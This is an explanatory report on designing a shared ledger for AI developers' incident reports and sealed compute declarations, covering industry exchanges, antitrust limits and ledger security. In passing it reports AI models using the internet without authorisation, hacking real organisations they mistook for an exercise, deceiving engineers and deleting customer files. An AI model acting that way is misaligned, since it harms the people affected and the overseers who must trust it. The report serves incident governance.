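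A could give the same two numbers to the European Commission with its official notice. The Commission, which must protect trade secrets, could then check that A had given it the same figure as the auditor. This check is one of the few things a shared ledger would add to the notices A already has to send. Without it, a developer could give each authority a different figure.

The members would also need a rule for when A must open the commitment to everyone. They might choose the model's release, a fixed delay such as a year, or a serious incident involving the model. If A refused, the others could prove that it had broken the contract but would still not have the figure. Depositing the figure and *r* with the auditor in advance would prevent this.

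When B and C don't need the exact figure, A can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that the number in its commitment is greater than 10²⁶ without revealing the number. B and C would then know that A had accepted the duties of a large run. The proof would not show whether the committed number was accurate, so it would not detect a false declaration.

### What timing gives away

A commitment hides the compute figure, but the ledger still shows that an entry was made and when. If A records a plan in late February and a result at the start of June, B can infer that A has trained a large model for about three months. If B has also read in the press that A's new data centre has 30,000 chips, it can estimate the compute from the hardware. Assuming utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, B would put the run between 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

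The first entry alone may be valuable. A developer typically commits its machines no more than two weeks before training, so B would know almost at once that A had started, and could guess when the new model would be ready. A second commitment in April might suggest that the first run had failed. (Rivals that share their plans for computing capacity may also run into antitrust law, even if safety is the reason.)

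The members could hide the timing by filing on fixed dates. Each might submit five commitments on the first of every month, whether or not it had anything to declare. A would use one for A-18 and fill each of the other four with the words "no run" and a fresh random number. All five would look the same from outside. The orderer would learn no more than B would, as long as A sent nothing between the dates.

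This makes the record less precise. A plan that A settles on 2 March would not reach the ledger until 1 April, when training might be well under way, so the entry could not prove that A had fixed its figure before training began. Filing every week would shorten the wait but require more empty entries. A would still have to meet the EU's two-week deadline separately.

Some of this secrecy is temporary. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. Once A's model is listed, B and C will have good reason to think it passed 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can also list smaller models for other reasons.

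## The Frontier Model Forum and SAFE: how companies exchange AI incident information now

Rival AI developers already exchange some safety information without a ledger. The nearest thing to the log that A, B and C might share is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. Neither covers the size of training runs, and antitrust law gives developers a good reason not to share it.

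### The Forum's 2025 agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. Six firms took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists the three categories of information they may share.

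| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards; poisoned training data |
| Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them | Likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; acting autonomously |

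A firm that receives information may use it for only nine purposes. Five are mainly defensive: detecting threats, improving safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in its own systems and planning for incidents. The other four are safety evaluations, safety research, safer model development and internal safety policies. If firm B told firm A about a prompt that defeats B's safeguards, A could train its own model to resist the prompt, but it could not use the report to win over B's customers.

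The Forum is in roughly the same position as O. It built the legal and technical arrangements for the exchange, designed to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped produce practical resources against misuse. It now wants to bring in other developers and explore sharing information with governments.

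The brief gives no example of an improvement and no count of exchanges, so a reader cannot tell how much the six firms shared or whether one firm supplied most of it. It also leaves out the terms of custody, including where the Forum stores the information, whether its staff can read it and whether anyone audits the system. A, B and C would want all of this in writing before they trusted O with an incident report.

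The incidents of 2026 were an early test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the pilot, and the unauthorised internet use that an OpenAI team saw in late May arguably counts as a capability of concern. But Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public post in July. OpenAI probably never sent a warning through the Forum, since its own leaders had not grasped what the team had seen, but it may have sent one that did not prompt a search.

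### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum argues that people often confuse three activities, and that a system designed for one will do the others badly.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company, reporting to an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
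| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

The log that A, B and C have in mind would have fixed triggers and deadlines, like incident reporting, but the reports would go to competitors, as in information sharing, so it does not fully match any of these columns.

The Forum warns against designing an exchange that accidentally triggers legal reporting duties, because companies would then share less. Suppose B tells A and C on a Monday that one of its models has deceived its engineers. California's fifteen-day deadline runs from discovery, so if the event qualifies, B's message proves that the fifteen days had begun by Monday. B's lawyers might hold the message back until they had decided whether B had to report the event to the state.

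The Forum represents companies that these duties would apply to, so it has an interest in keeping them narrow. Its warning is still reasonable if it means that joining an exchange should not create a new duty. A rule that excused B from reporting a serious incident to the state because B had already told its rivals would be much harder to justify, and the Forum does not ask for one. The law can keep reporting to the state separate from sharing with rivals by making the duty to report depend on what happened, regardless of where B first recorded it.

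GovAI, the think tank, wants governments to require reports of near misses, while the Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better, because too many compulsory reports would make the important ones hard to find. The events of May somewhat support GovAI's position, since a voluntary channel was open and the warning still seems to have stayed inside one company. But a legal duty would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised the event as a near miss.

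The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, since they lead to unreliable reports.

### SAFE

SAFE addresses this problem through staged reporting. The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack. The alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120 by 4 August, when it published its draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

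Under the draft, which Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes in detail, members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The other deadlines are as follows.

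| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send a first, confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

The draft settles one argument about Anthropic's hacking tests, in which the models mostly mistook real organisations for part of an exercise. Believing that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." It is less clear whether the false police tip is reportable, since anyone may fill in a public web form.

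SAFE's deadlines would have made little difference once Anthropic had found its three hacking incidents. It had found them by Friday 24 July, so a first report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, about when Anthropic published its account. The deadlines might have mattered more for OpenAI's sighting in late May. If SAFE had existed then, and OpenAI had joined and treated the sighting as a near miss, a report would have been due by early June, possibly before Anthropic's June incident.

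Reports would go to SAFE, which would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. A and C could learn from B's failure without necessarily seeing B's original report. This lowers the risk of a leak to a rival, but B would have to trust SAFE to keep the report secure and not to overlook it. The draft would also let government agencies take part as "non-controlling observers". If the agencies could read confidential reports, companies might share less, as the Forum fears.

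The alliance is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour like the one for pilots who report to NASA. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an AI agent can see everything the agent does, and compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, Nvidia helped to write the proposal, and the developers with the most to disclose, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared.

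The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends neutral governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Neutrality would have been hard to promise while Nvidia ran the Open Secure AI Alliance, because Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose failures SAFE would examine. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance in early September to give it what the foundation calls a neutral home.

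SAFE itself had not started work by then. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2 September 2026) calls it a proposed framework, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three large developers outside SAFE, are working on their own standards body, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

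The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

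*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that story by 李, gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do. SAFA would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or who could join. The group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worried that the standards would shut out competitors.

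A ledger for A, B and C would need a common definition of an incident and an auditor all three accept. SAFA could supply both without running a ledger.

SAFA's enforcement is uncertain. The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA works partly because federal law requires most brokers to join and because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Stan reports that the companies had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and with no such law behind it, a developer that disliked a ruling might leave.

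### What competitors may tell each other

SAFA, SAFE and the Forum all involve competitors discussing their operations, as a ledger would. Antitrust law does not forbid this in itself, but the United States and the European Union forbid agreements that restrict competition. An exchange of information can be evidence of a hidden agreement, for example to delay new models, and can itself break the law if it leads the companies to compete less. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the US Supreme Court recognised that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can make markets work better, so American courts usually weigh their effects case by case.

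A case against an exchange between A, B and C would have roughly these premises:

1. A, B and C compete in a market with few other suppliers.
2. They share information that a company would normally keep from its competitors.
3. The information helps each of them predict what the others will do about prices, output or new products.
4. As a result they compete less, so customers pay more or wait longer for better models.
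5. The benefits to safety do not make up for this harm, or the companies could have achieved them by sharing less.

A, B and C could hardly deny that they compete, or that they would normally keep incident reports and training plans to themselves. The dispute would mostly be about whether the information helps them predict each other's moves, and incident reports and training plans differ greatly in how much they help with that.

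### Past incidents and future training runs

If B reports that its agent deleted a customer's files because of a fault in the software that limits the agent's permissions, A and C learn how to look for the same fault, but very little about B's prices or its next product. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission reasoned similarly about hacking threats in a 2014 joint policy statement on cybersecurity. They said that technical details of a threat are very different from prices, output or business plans, and that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing those details through a properly designed system.

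An incident report can still reveal too much about B's business, such as when it plans to launch the faulty model. B can reduce this risk by leaving out release dates, prices and customers' names. The companies' response to the report carries more risk. A may decide on its own to postpone a model with the same fault, but if A, B and C agree to postpone their models, they have agreed to limit what they sell.

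A declaration of a future run is riskier. Suppose company A is hurrying to release a model in September because it expects one from company B in October. B then declares that it will not start training until November. A can now delay its release until the new year and keep selling its old model at the old price. Customers wait several months longer for a new model, even though the companies never agreed to a delay.

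Chips are also arguably an AI developer's production capacity, since the same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list current and future production capacity among the kinds of information whose exchange can be unlawful by its nature, in which case the Commission need not prove that the exchange affected the market. Information about a finished run is less sensitive, particularly once the model is on sale, although the run's size still gives rivals some idea of what A can afford next.

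A safety motive does not necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A, B and C would have trouble defending an agreement to build smaller models on similar grounds. They could more easily defend exchanging incident reports, because that leaves each of them free to compete.

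The European Commission made a comparable distinction in a 2021 case against carmakers. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the companies' technical cooperation, such as discussions of quality standards for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

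### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly supported it. Six days later, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

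The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies may follow a rival's public lead without one, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs more than parallel behaviour to proceed. The subscribers may therefore be more interested in the companies' private discussions. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that talks about a standards body had begun before Amodei's essay. Those talks gave the companies an opportunity to agree to slow down, although discussing testing standards is not itself such an agreement.

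A ledger could help either side in a case like this. If A, B and C had all recorded their training plans and then scaled them back, the subscribers would have a signed, dated record of what each company knew about the others. If the ledger contained only incident reports, the companies could use it to show that their official exchange had stayed within its limits, but not that they hadn't also communicated outside it, for example by telephone.

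### Aggregating and delaying the figures

The members could ask O to collect their compute plans and publish only the total. With three members, this hides very little. Suppose the total is 6 × 10²⁶ operations and A's share is 2 × 10²⁶. A can subtract its share to learn that B and C together plan 4 × 10²⁶. If the press has already estimated C's run at about 10²⁶, A can work out that B's is about 3 × 10²⁶.

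The American agencies once had a numerical test for surveys of prices and wages in health care. They would normally leave a survey alone if it met all of these conditions:

- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each figure.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 per cent of a figure.
- Nobody could identify an individual provider's data.

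The test never applied to AI, and the agencies withdrew it in 2023, but it shows how far a ledger with three members is from what they once considered safe. A, B and C are fewer than the five participants the test required, and at least one of them must account for a third or more of any total, which exceeds the test's limit of a quarter. The six firms in the Forum's pilot could meet both numerical requirements if no firm accounted for more than a quarter of the computation.

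An exchange of data can be unlawful even if it passes through a third party. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat processors and sells them detailed reports. The department alleged that the processors used the reports to raise prices and limit supply, even though the reports did not name the companies behind the figures. The European guidelines also cover such exchanges. They treat combined data as much less risky when it is hard to trace to one company, and they set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless.

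Delaying the disclosure of compute plans protects them better than sharing only their combined total. If company A's plan stays secret until its model is on sale, companies B and C cannot use it to time their own releases. A can still put a commitment on the ledger before training starts, on a fixed filing date so that the entry does not reveal when the run begins.

O could pass on incident reports at once but keep compute figures closed until each model's release. B's warning about a fault is most useful on the day B finds it, and sharing it carries little antitrust risk if B leaves out its commercial plans.

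### A waiver or clearer guidance

The companies disagree about whether they need protection from antitrust law. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, does not think the three companies need one to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He pointed out that airlines have long helped each other with safety. Both positions make sense if they concern different activities, since companies probably don't need a waiver to exchange incident reports but probably do need one to decide jointly to slow down.

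Developers have no exemption like the one for ocean carriers, but Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited one. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This would cover much of what belongs in an incident log. The list does not include training plans, so A, B and C could not assume that the bill protected their compute declarations. By mid-September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

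Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce publication, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. American companies lost an important source of such guidance in December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had treated old and combined data as less risky to share than current or future data about individual companies.

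A, B and C could ask the Justice Department for a business review of their ledger. In a business review, companies describe what they plan to do and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. They would have a much better chance of a favourable answer for the incident log alone than for a ledger that also showed each member's next training run. Even a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers have done.

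## A ledger for rival AI developers: comparing the cases and testing a design

| Record | Who can contradict a false entry | Cost of delay | Cost of disclosure | Cost of omission | Who can enforce entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Ports, customs officers and cargo owners | The container waits and storage fees build up | Rivals learn who a carrier's customers are | The port does not release the container | Ports and customs authorities |
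| Bank payments | The payer, the payee and their banks | Late bills or a refused payment | Outsiders learn about customers' finances | The payee goes unpaid and complains | The payee, courts and bank supervisors |
| Passport certificates | The issuing state | Officers may accept passports signed with a stolen key | None, because the certificates are public | Border equipment cannot fully check the state's passports | Nobody directly, but the state's own travellers suffer |
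| Web certificates | The website's owner | A new site does not load | Very little | Browsers reject the certificate | Browser makers |
| AI incident reports | The developer's staff and sometimes a customer | Other developers may repeat the failure | Lawsuits, lost customers and new attacks | Often none for the developer, but others miss the warning | Regulators in the most serious cases, otherwise only a contract |
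| Compute declarations | A cloud company or an auditor | A late plan is weaker evidence | Rivals learn a developer's spending and timing | None at first, but possible fines above a legal threshold | Regulators above a threshold, and cloud companies if they choose |

When an entry is missing from shipping, bank, passport or web records, the omission soon causes trouble for the party that left it out or for someone else who will complain. But an AI developer that doesn't report an incident usually avoids trouble, and others bear the loss. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes the same point, that sharing an incident burdens the company that shares it but benefits everyone who learns from it.

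*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a collective action problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer who reports an incident loses 3 through legal fees and bad publicity, while each of the other two developers gains 2 because it can fix the same fault. If A, B and C each report one incident, each loses 3 and gains 2 + 2 = 4, so each ends up 1 better off. If B stays silent while A and C report, B gains 4 and loses nothing, while A and C each end up with 2 − 3 = −1. A and C then have good reason to stop reporting too.

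A penalty for not reporting an incident could change B's choice if B thought it was likely enough to be caught. If the others have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty must be more than 15, since 0.2 × 15 = 3. A ledger does little to raise that chance, but a signed 90-day statement that B had no incidents would make a large penalty easier to justify.

The other main difference is that passport and web certificates are public, while A, B and C have to worry about who reads their records.

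### Who could be the orderer

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly be the orderer.

| Candidate | Funding | Legal compulsion | Security | If it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the developers | Its own budget | Anyone who sues it could demand its rivals' entries too | Its staff, or its own AI agents, might get into the log | Its rivals have to rebuild the service |
| A cloud company | Fees that are tiny next to its other sales | Courts in every country where it operates | Strong, but an insider might reach several members' machines | It might drop a small product at short notice |
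| A government agency | Taxes, subject to each year's budget | Other agencies and public-records requests | A likely target for foreign spies | A new government could end the programme |
| An industry body | Membership fees | Courts where it is based | Depends on a small staff | Members might refuse to pay for a replacement |
| An independent non-profit | Fees, grants or an endowment | Courts where it is based | Depends on a small staff | Records are at risk unless it has a reserve and a successor |

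A rival developer would be the hardest for the others to accept as orderer. Cloud companies have the skill and the machines, but the largest ones also invest in AI developers, sell them computing power and compete with them. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of it and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares carry no votes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may learn things about its operations that help their competing products.

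OpenAI has similar ties. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and released seven models of its own in June (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*).

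A company with money in two rivals arguably has less reason to favour either, but this would not reassure a third developer in which it had no stake. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so if Amazon were the orderer, it would have a financial reason to want damaging reports about Anthropic to arrive late or not at all.

Members could not rely on public filings to find all these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the tie in only four cases, including that of SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI is a rival developer. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but its prospectus did not mention the company. The ledger's contract should therefore require every member, and O, to declare such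 ties to the others.

A government agency, unlike a private orderer, could be given the power to fine a developer that files nothing. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries that would record, among other things, the computation used in training. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal duty to report incidents, aimed at threats to national security. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggests a voluntary pilot in which developers would share their compute use and test results with a government office.

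But B is less likely to report candidly to an agency that can punish it. In American aviation, NASA takes such reports and a separate agency enforces the rules. A developer might also refuse to let a foreign government run the ledger. An agency could have a legal right to read certain entries without serving as the orderer.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum already has staff and contracts with several developers, but its members control its budget and could narrow what it collects. The proposed SAFE exchange would spread control more widely, though some of its backers sell to the developers.

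An independent non-profit has the fewest conflicts, so O is a non-profit in the design below. It would still depend on its members for money. If A, B and C paid equal shares, each could threaten to leave, which would cut O's income by a third. O should therefore hold at least a year's costs in reserve, which would give members more time to move their records than TradeLens's four months or Contour's five weeks. It should also name a successor in advance, and it should store no readable reports so that a court or a thief could get little from it.

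### Four nodes, three signatures

Suppose A, B, C and O each run one ordering node, and a block is final once three of them have signed it, as Fabric's SmartBFT requires with four nodes. O can no longer suppress a report by itself. A, B and C can still produce blocks if O closes, but all three must sign each one.

Any two developers can halt the log. If A and B switch off their nodes, only C and O remain, and two signatures are not enough. A and B might do this when C tries to report a fault in software that all three use. C would have trouble proving that they did it on purpose, so the contract should treat a long failure to sign as a breach, whatever the reason, and let C file with an auditor in the meantime.

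If A and B are dishonest, they can also sign two conflicting histories. For example, if A's node is the leader, it can send C a version of block 58 that contains C's report and send O a version without it.

| | A | B | C | O | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 58 with C's report | Signs | Signs | Signs | Never receives it | 3 |
| Block 58 without C's report | Signs | Signs | Never receives it | Signs | 3 |

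C and O are both honest, and each signs only one version. C believes its report is on the record, but a regulator who reads O's copy will not find it. A and B can hide this only until C and O compare their records. If C and O exchange the fingerprint of the latest block every day, over a connection that A and B don't control, they will soon find A's and B's signatures on both versions.

Extra nodes help if outsiders run them. With seven nodes, five must sign each block, and two developers together cannot halt or split the log. All three together could still do both. Preventing that takes ten nodes, seven of them run by outsiders, and seven signatures on each block. That is a lot of infrastructure for a log that may receive only a few entries a week.

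The nodes also need different hosts. If two of the four ran at the same cloud company, one outage there could halt the log, and an insider with access to both nodes' keys could help sign conflicting blocks. Developers that buy computing power from the same few suppliers would have to check that their nodes don't share a host.

### One incident report and its correction

Suppose B finds on 3 March that its agent has been deleting a customer's files, probably since 1 March. B's first report should be short. Under the European Commission's template, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definite cause in a final report, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). FAS, an American think tank, recommends forms that require very little information but allow a lot, to ease companies' fear of leaks.

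B marks the start date as "estimated" and the detection date as "known", then files the report as follows:

1. B makes a commitment to the text.
2. B encrypts the text and the commitment's random number and sends both to A, C and the auditor.
3. B signs an entry that contains only the commitment and a report number, B-7. O or the auditor checks its format and endorses it. A and C have no vote, so they cannot block it.
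4. B sends the entry to all four nodes. Three sign block 212, and B counts the report as filed when its own peer receives the block.
5. A, C and the auditor check the text they received against the commitment.

O never sees the text. It learns only that B has filed a report and when.

On 10 March, B discovers that the agent deleted 4,000 files, not the 40 in its first report. It files a correction, B-7.1, which refers to B-7 and explains the change. Both entries stay in the chain. The ledger's program marks B-7.1 as current, so readers see the corrected figure but can still look up what B reported a week earlier. Only B can correct its own reports, but the customer or the auditor can attach a signed objection.

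If the agent deletes more files in April, B has to decide whether to correct the old report or file a new one. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because nobody has settled whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or several. The members could give each recurrence its own number and a link to B-7, so that readers could count them either way.

### One sealed compute declaration

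A records its training run A-18 in a similar way, but sends the figure only to the auditor. On 1 March, A files its five monthly commitments, one containing the planned total of 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations and four empty ones to disguise it. The auditor opens all five, then signs an entry confirming that they open correctly. On 1 June, A files the result in the same way.

By August, further training has raised the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so A must correct its declaration. If A used a public label such as "correction to June's second entry", B and C could tell which of June's entries was real. A therefore puts the reference to A-18 inside the new commitment, where only the auditor can see it. When A releases the model, it publishes the three figures with their random numbers, and B and C check them against the chain.

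### A demand for deletion

In May, an employee of B's customer learns that B's report contains her name and asks B to erase it. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure in many cases, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for a legal claim. Nobody can remove block 212 without breaking the chain, but the block contains only a commitment. B, A, C and the auditor can delete the name from their copies of the text.

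However, the edited text no longer matches the commitment. B could file a new version without the name, and the auditor could sign an entry confirming that nothing else had changed. A neater solution is for B to commit to each field separately from the start. Everyone could then delete the name and its random number and still check the remaining fields. Without that random number, nobody could confirm a guess at the name.

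The ledger cannot prove that A has deleted its copy, and a regulator might still treat the commitment as personal data as long as anyone keeps the name and the number. Leaving names out of reports would be safer. Replacing them with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data disguised this way.

B might also use a deletion request to remove a report it regrets. The contract should allow deletion only where the law requires it and have the auditor check the reason first.

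### A member's exit

If C leaves and removes its node, three remain. Under the SmartBFT formula, two signatures are then enough for a block, so one dishonest node can sign a different history with each of the other two. If the members keep the old requirement of three signatures, any one node can halt the log. The members should admit a replacement before C's node is removed. The same problem arises if O closes. If A buys C, A controls two of the four nodes and can halt the log alone, so the contract should suspend the node of any member that a rival acquires.

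C's old entries stay in the chain, and its signatures on them remain valid. The members record the last block for which they accept C's key. Before leaving, C must give the auditor the documents behind its commitments and the random numbers for any compute figures it has not yet revealed. Otherwise those entries could become useless if C later closed or lost its files.

C also leaves with what it learned from A's and B's incident reports. The contract can require C to delete its copies, but C's engineers will remember much of what they read, and the others cannot check for hidden copies.

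### Why not a database?

If A, B and C all trust O, they could simply let it keep a database. In *Do you need a Blockchain?*, Wüst and Gervais turn this objection into a short test.

| Question | Answer for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Do you need to store data? | Yes |
| Is there more than one writer? | Yes with four nodes, no if O orders alone |
| Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? | Yes, if the members fully trust O |
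| Are all the writers known? | Yes |
| Are all the writers trusted? | No |
| Does the public need to verify the record? | No |

The test recommends against a blockchain if there is only one writer or if a trusted third party is always available. Without such a party, the answers to the other questions lead to a private permissioned ledger. Wüst and Gervais use "writer" to mean a party that takes part in agreeing on new blocks, not one that only submits entries. If O orders alone, it is the only writer, so the test recommends a database whether or not the members trust O.

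Others are even more sceptical. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, thinks the test is too favourable to blockchains. Bank of Canada's *Blockchain Revolution Without the Blockchain* (2018) argues that most of the promised benefits come from conventional elements such as encryption. The hashes and signatures that would protect B's report are older than Bitcoin, which supports this view.

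Wüst and Gervais also describe a dilemma about supply chains that applies to incident reports. The ledger will contain false data if nobody can trust the workers who record deliveries, but a shared database is enough if everybody can trust them. Skuchain, which built its supply-chain service on Fabric, told them that a single source of truth would be enough for most of its features.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that someone is honest one day and dishonest another. On 3 March, B may want A and C to know about the fault, but when the customer sues a year later, B may wish it had written something else. A ledger can preserve what B reported in March, although it cannot make B report honestly in the first place.

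The members may trust O in a similarly limited way. O gains little by putting A's declaration before B's report, so they can reasonably trust it to order the entries. Trusting O to store them is riskier, because an old report may decide a lawsuit worth millions, and someone might bribe an employee of O to change it. Wüst and Gervais point out that users of a central system may see different versions of the data and have to trust the operator to show them the right one.

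### A signed log with witnesses

A, B and C therefore have reason to want more than an ordinary database, but they may not need a ledger. O could instead run a signed log like those used for web certificates. A, B and C would be its witnesses, and readers would accept a tree head once two of the three had signed it.

| Problem | Four-node ledger | O's log with three witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| O changes an old entry | The other members' copies expose the change | The witnesses' checks fail |
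| O leaves out B's report | The other nodes can put it in a block | O's receipt, if it gave one, proves the omission, but the report stays out |
| Two readers see conflicting histories | Requires two dishonest nodes | Requires O and one dishonest witness |
| O goes offline | The log continues | The log stops until O returns or the members replace it |
| Two developers stop cooperating | The log stops | O can still add entries, but the new tree heads have too few signatures |

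On the witnessed log, two dishonest developers cannot create a split view without O's help. The members could also require all three witness signatures, which would prevent a split view as long as one witness was honest. Any one developer could then hold up the signatures, though O could still accept reports.

The log is also simpler to run. O needs a server, and each witness needs only a small program. The ledger needs four ordering nodes, a tested procedure for replacing a member, and a peer and a certificate authority for each organisation.

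For storing records honestly, the witnessed log is cheaper than the ledger and works about as well. The ledger's main advantages are that O cannot shut out a report and that the record keeps growing if O stops. The members could get most of this by filing every entry in two logs with different operators, much as browsers require receipts from more than one operator. The two logs might order some entries differently, but this rarely matters for incident reports. A ledger would be worth the extra cost if the members needed one agreed sequence or wanted every peer to enforce the same rules automatically.

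### Earlier proposals for AI records on ledgers

Most published proposals for recording AI work on permissioned ledgers involve organisations that do business with each other. *Ownership preserving AI Market Places using Blockchain* (2020) presents a Fabric system on which data owners, cloud companies and AI developers record what they did in a training job. These records resemble compute declarations that the cloud company also signs, but they are meant as evidence for settling disputes between a developer and its suppliers. The system could handle up to 70 models a second with 12 peers and about 30 with 24.

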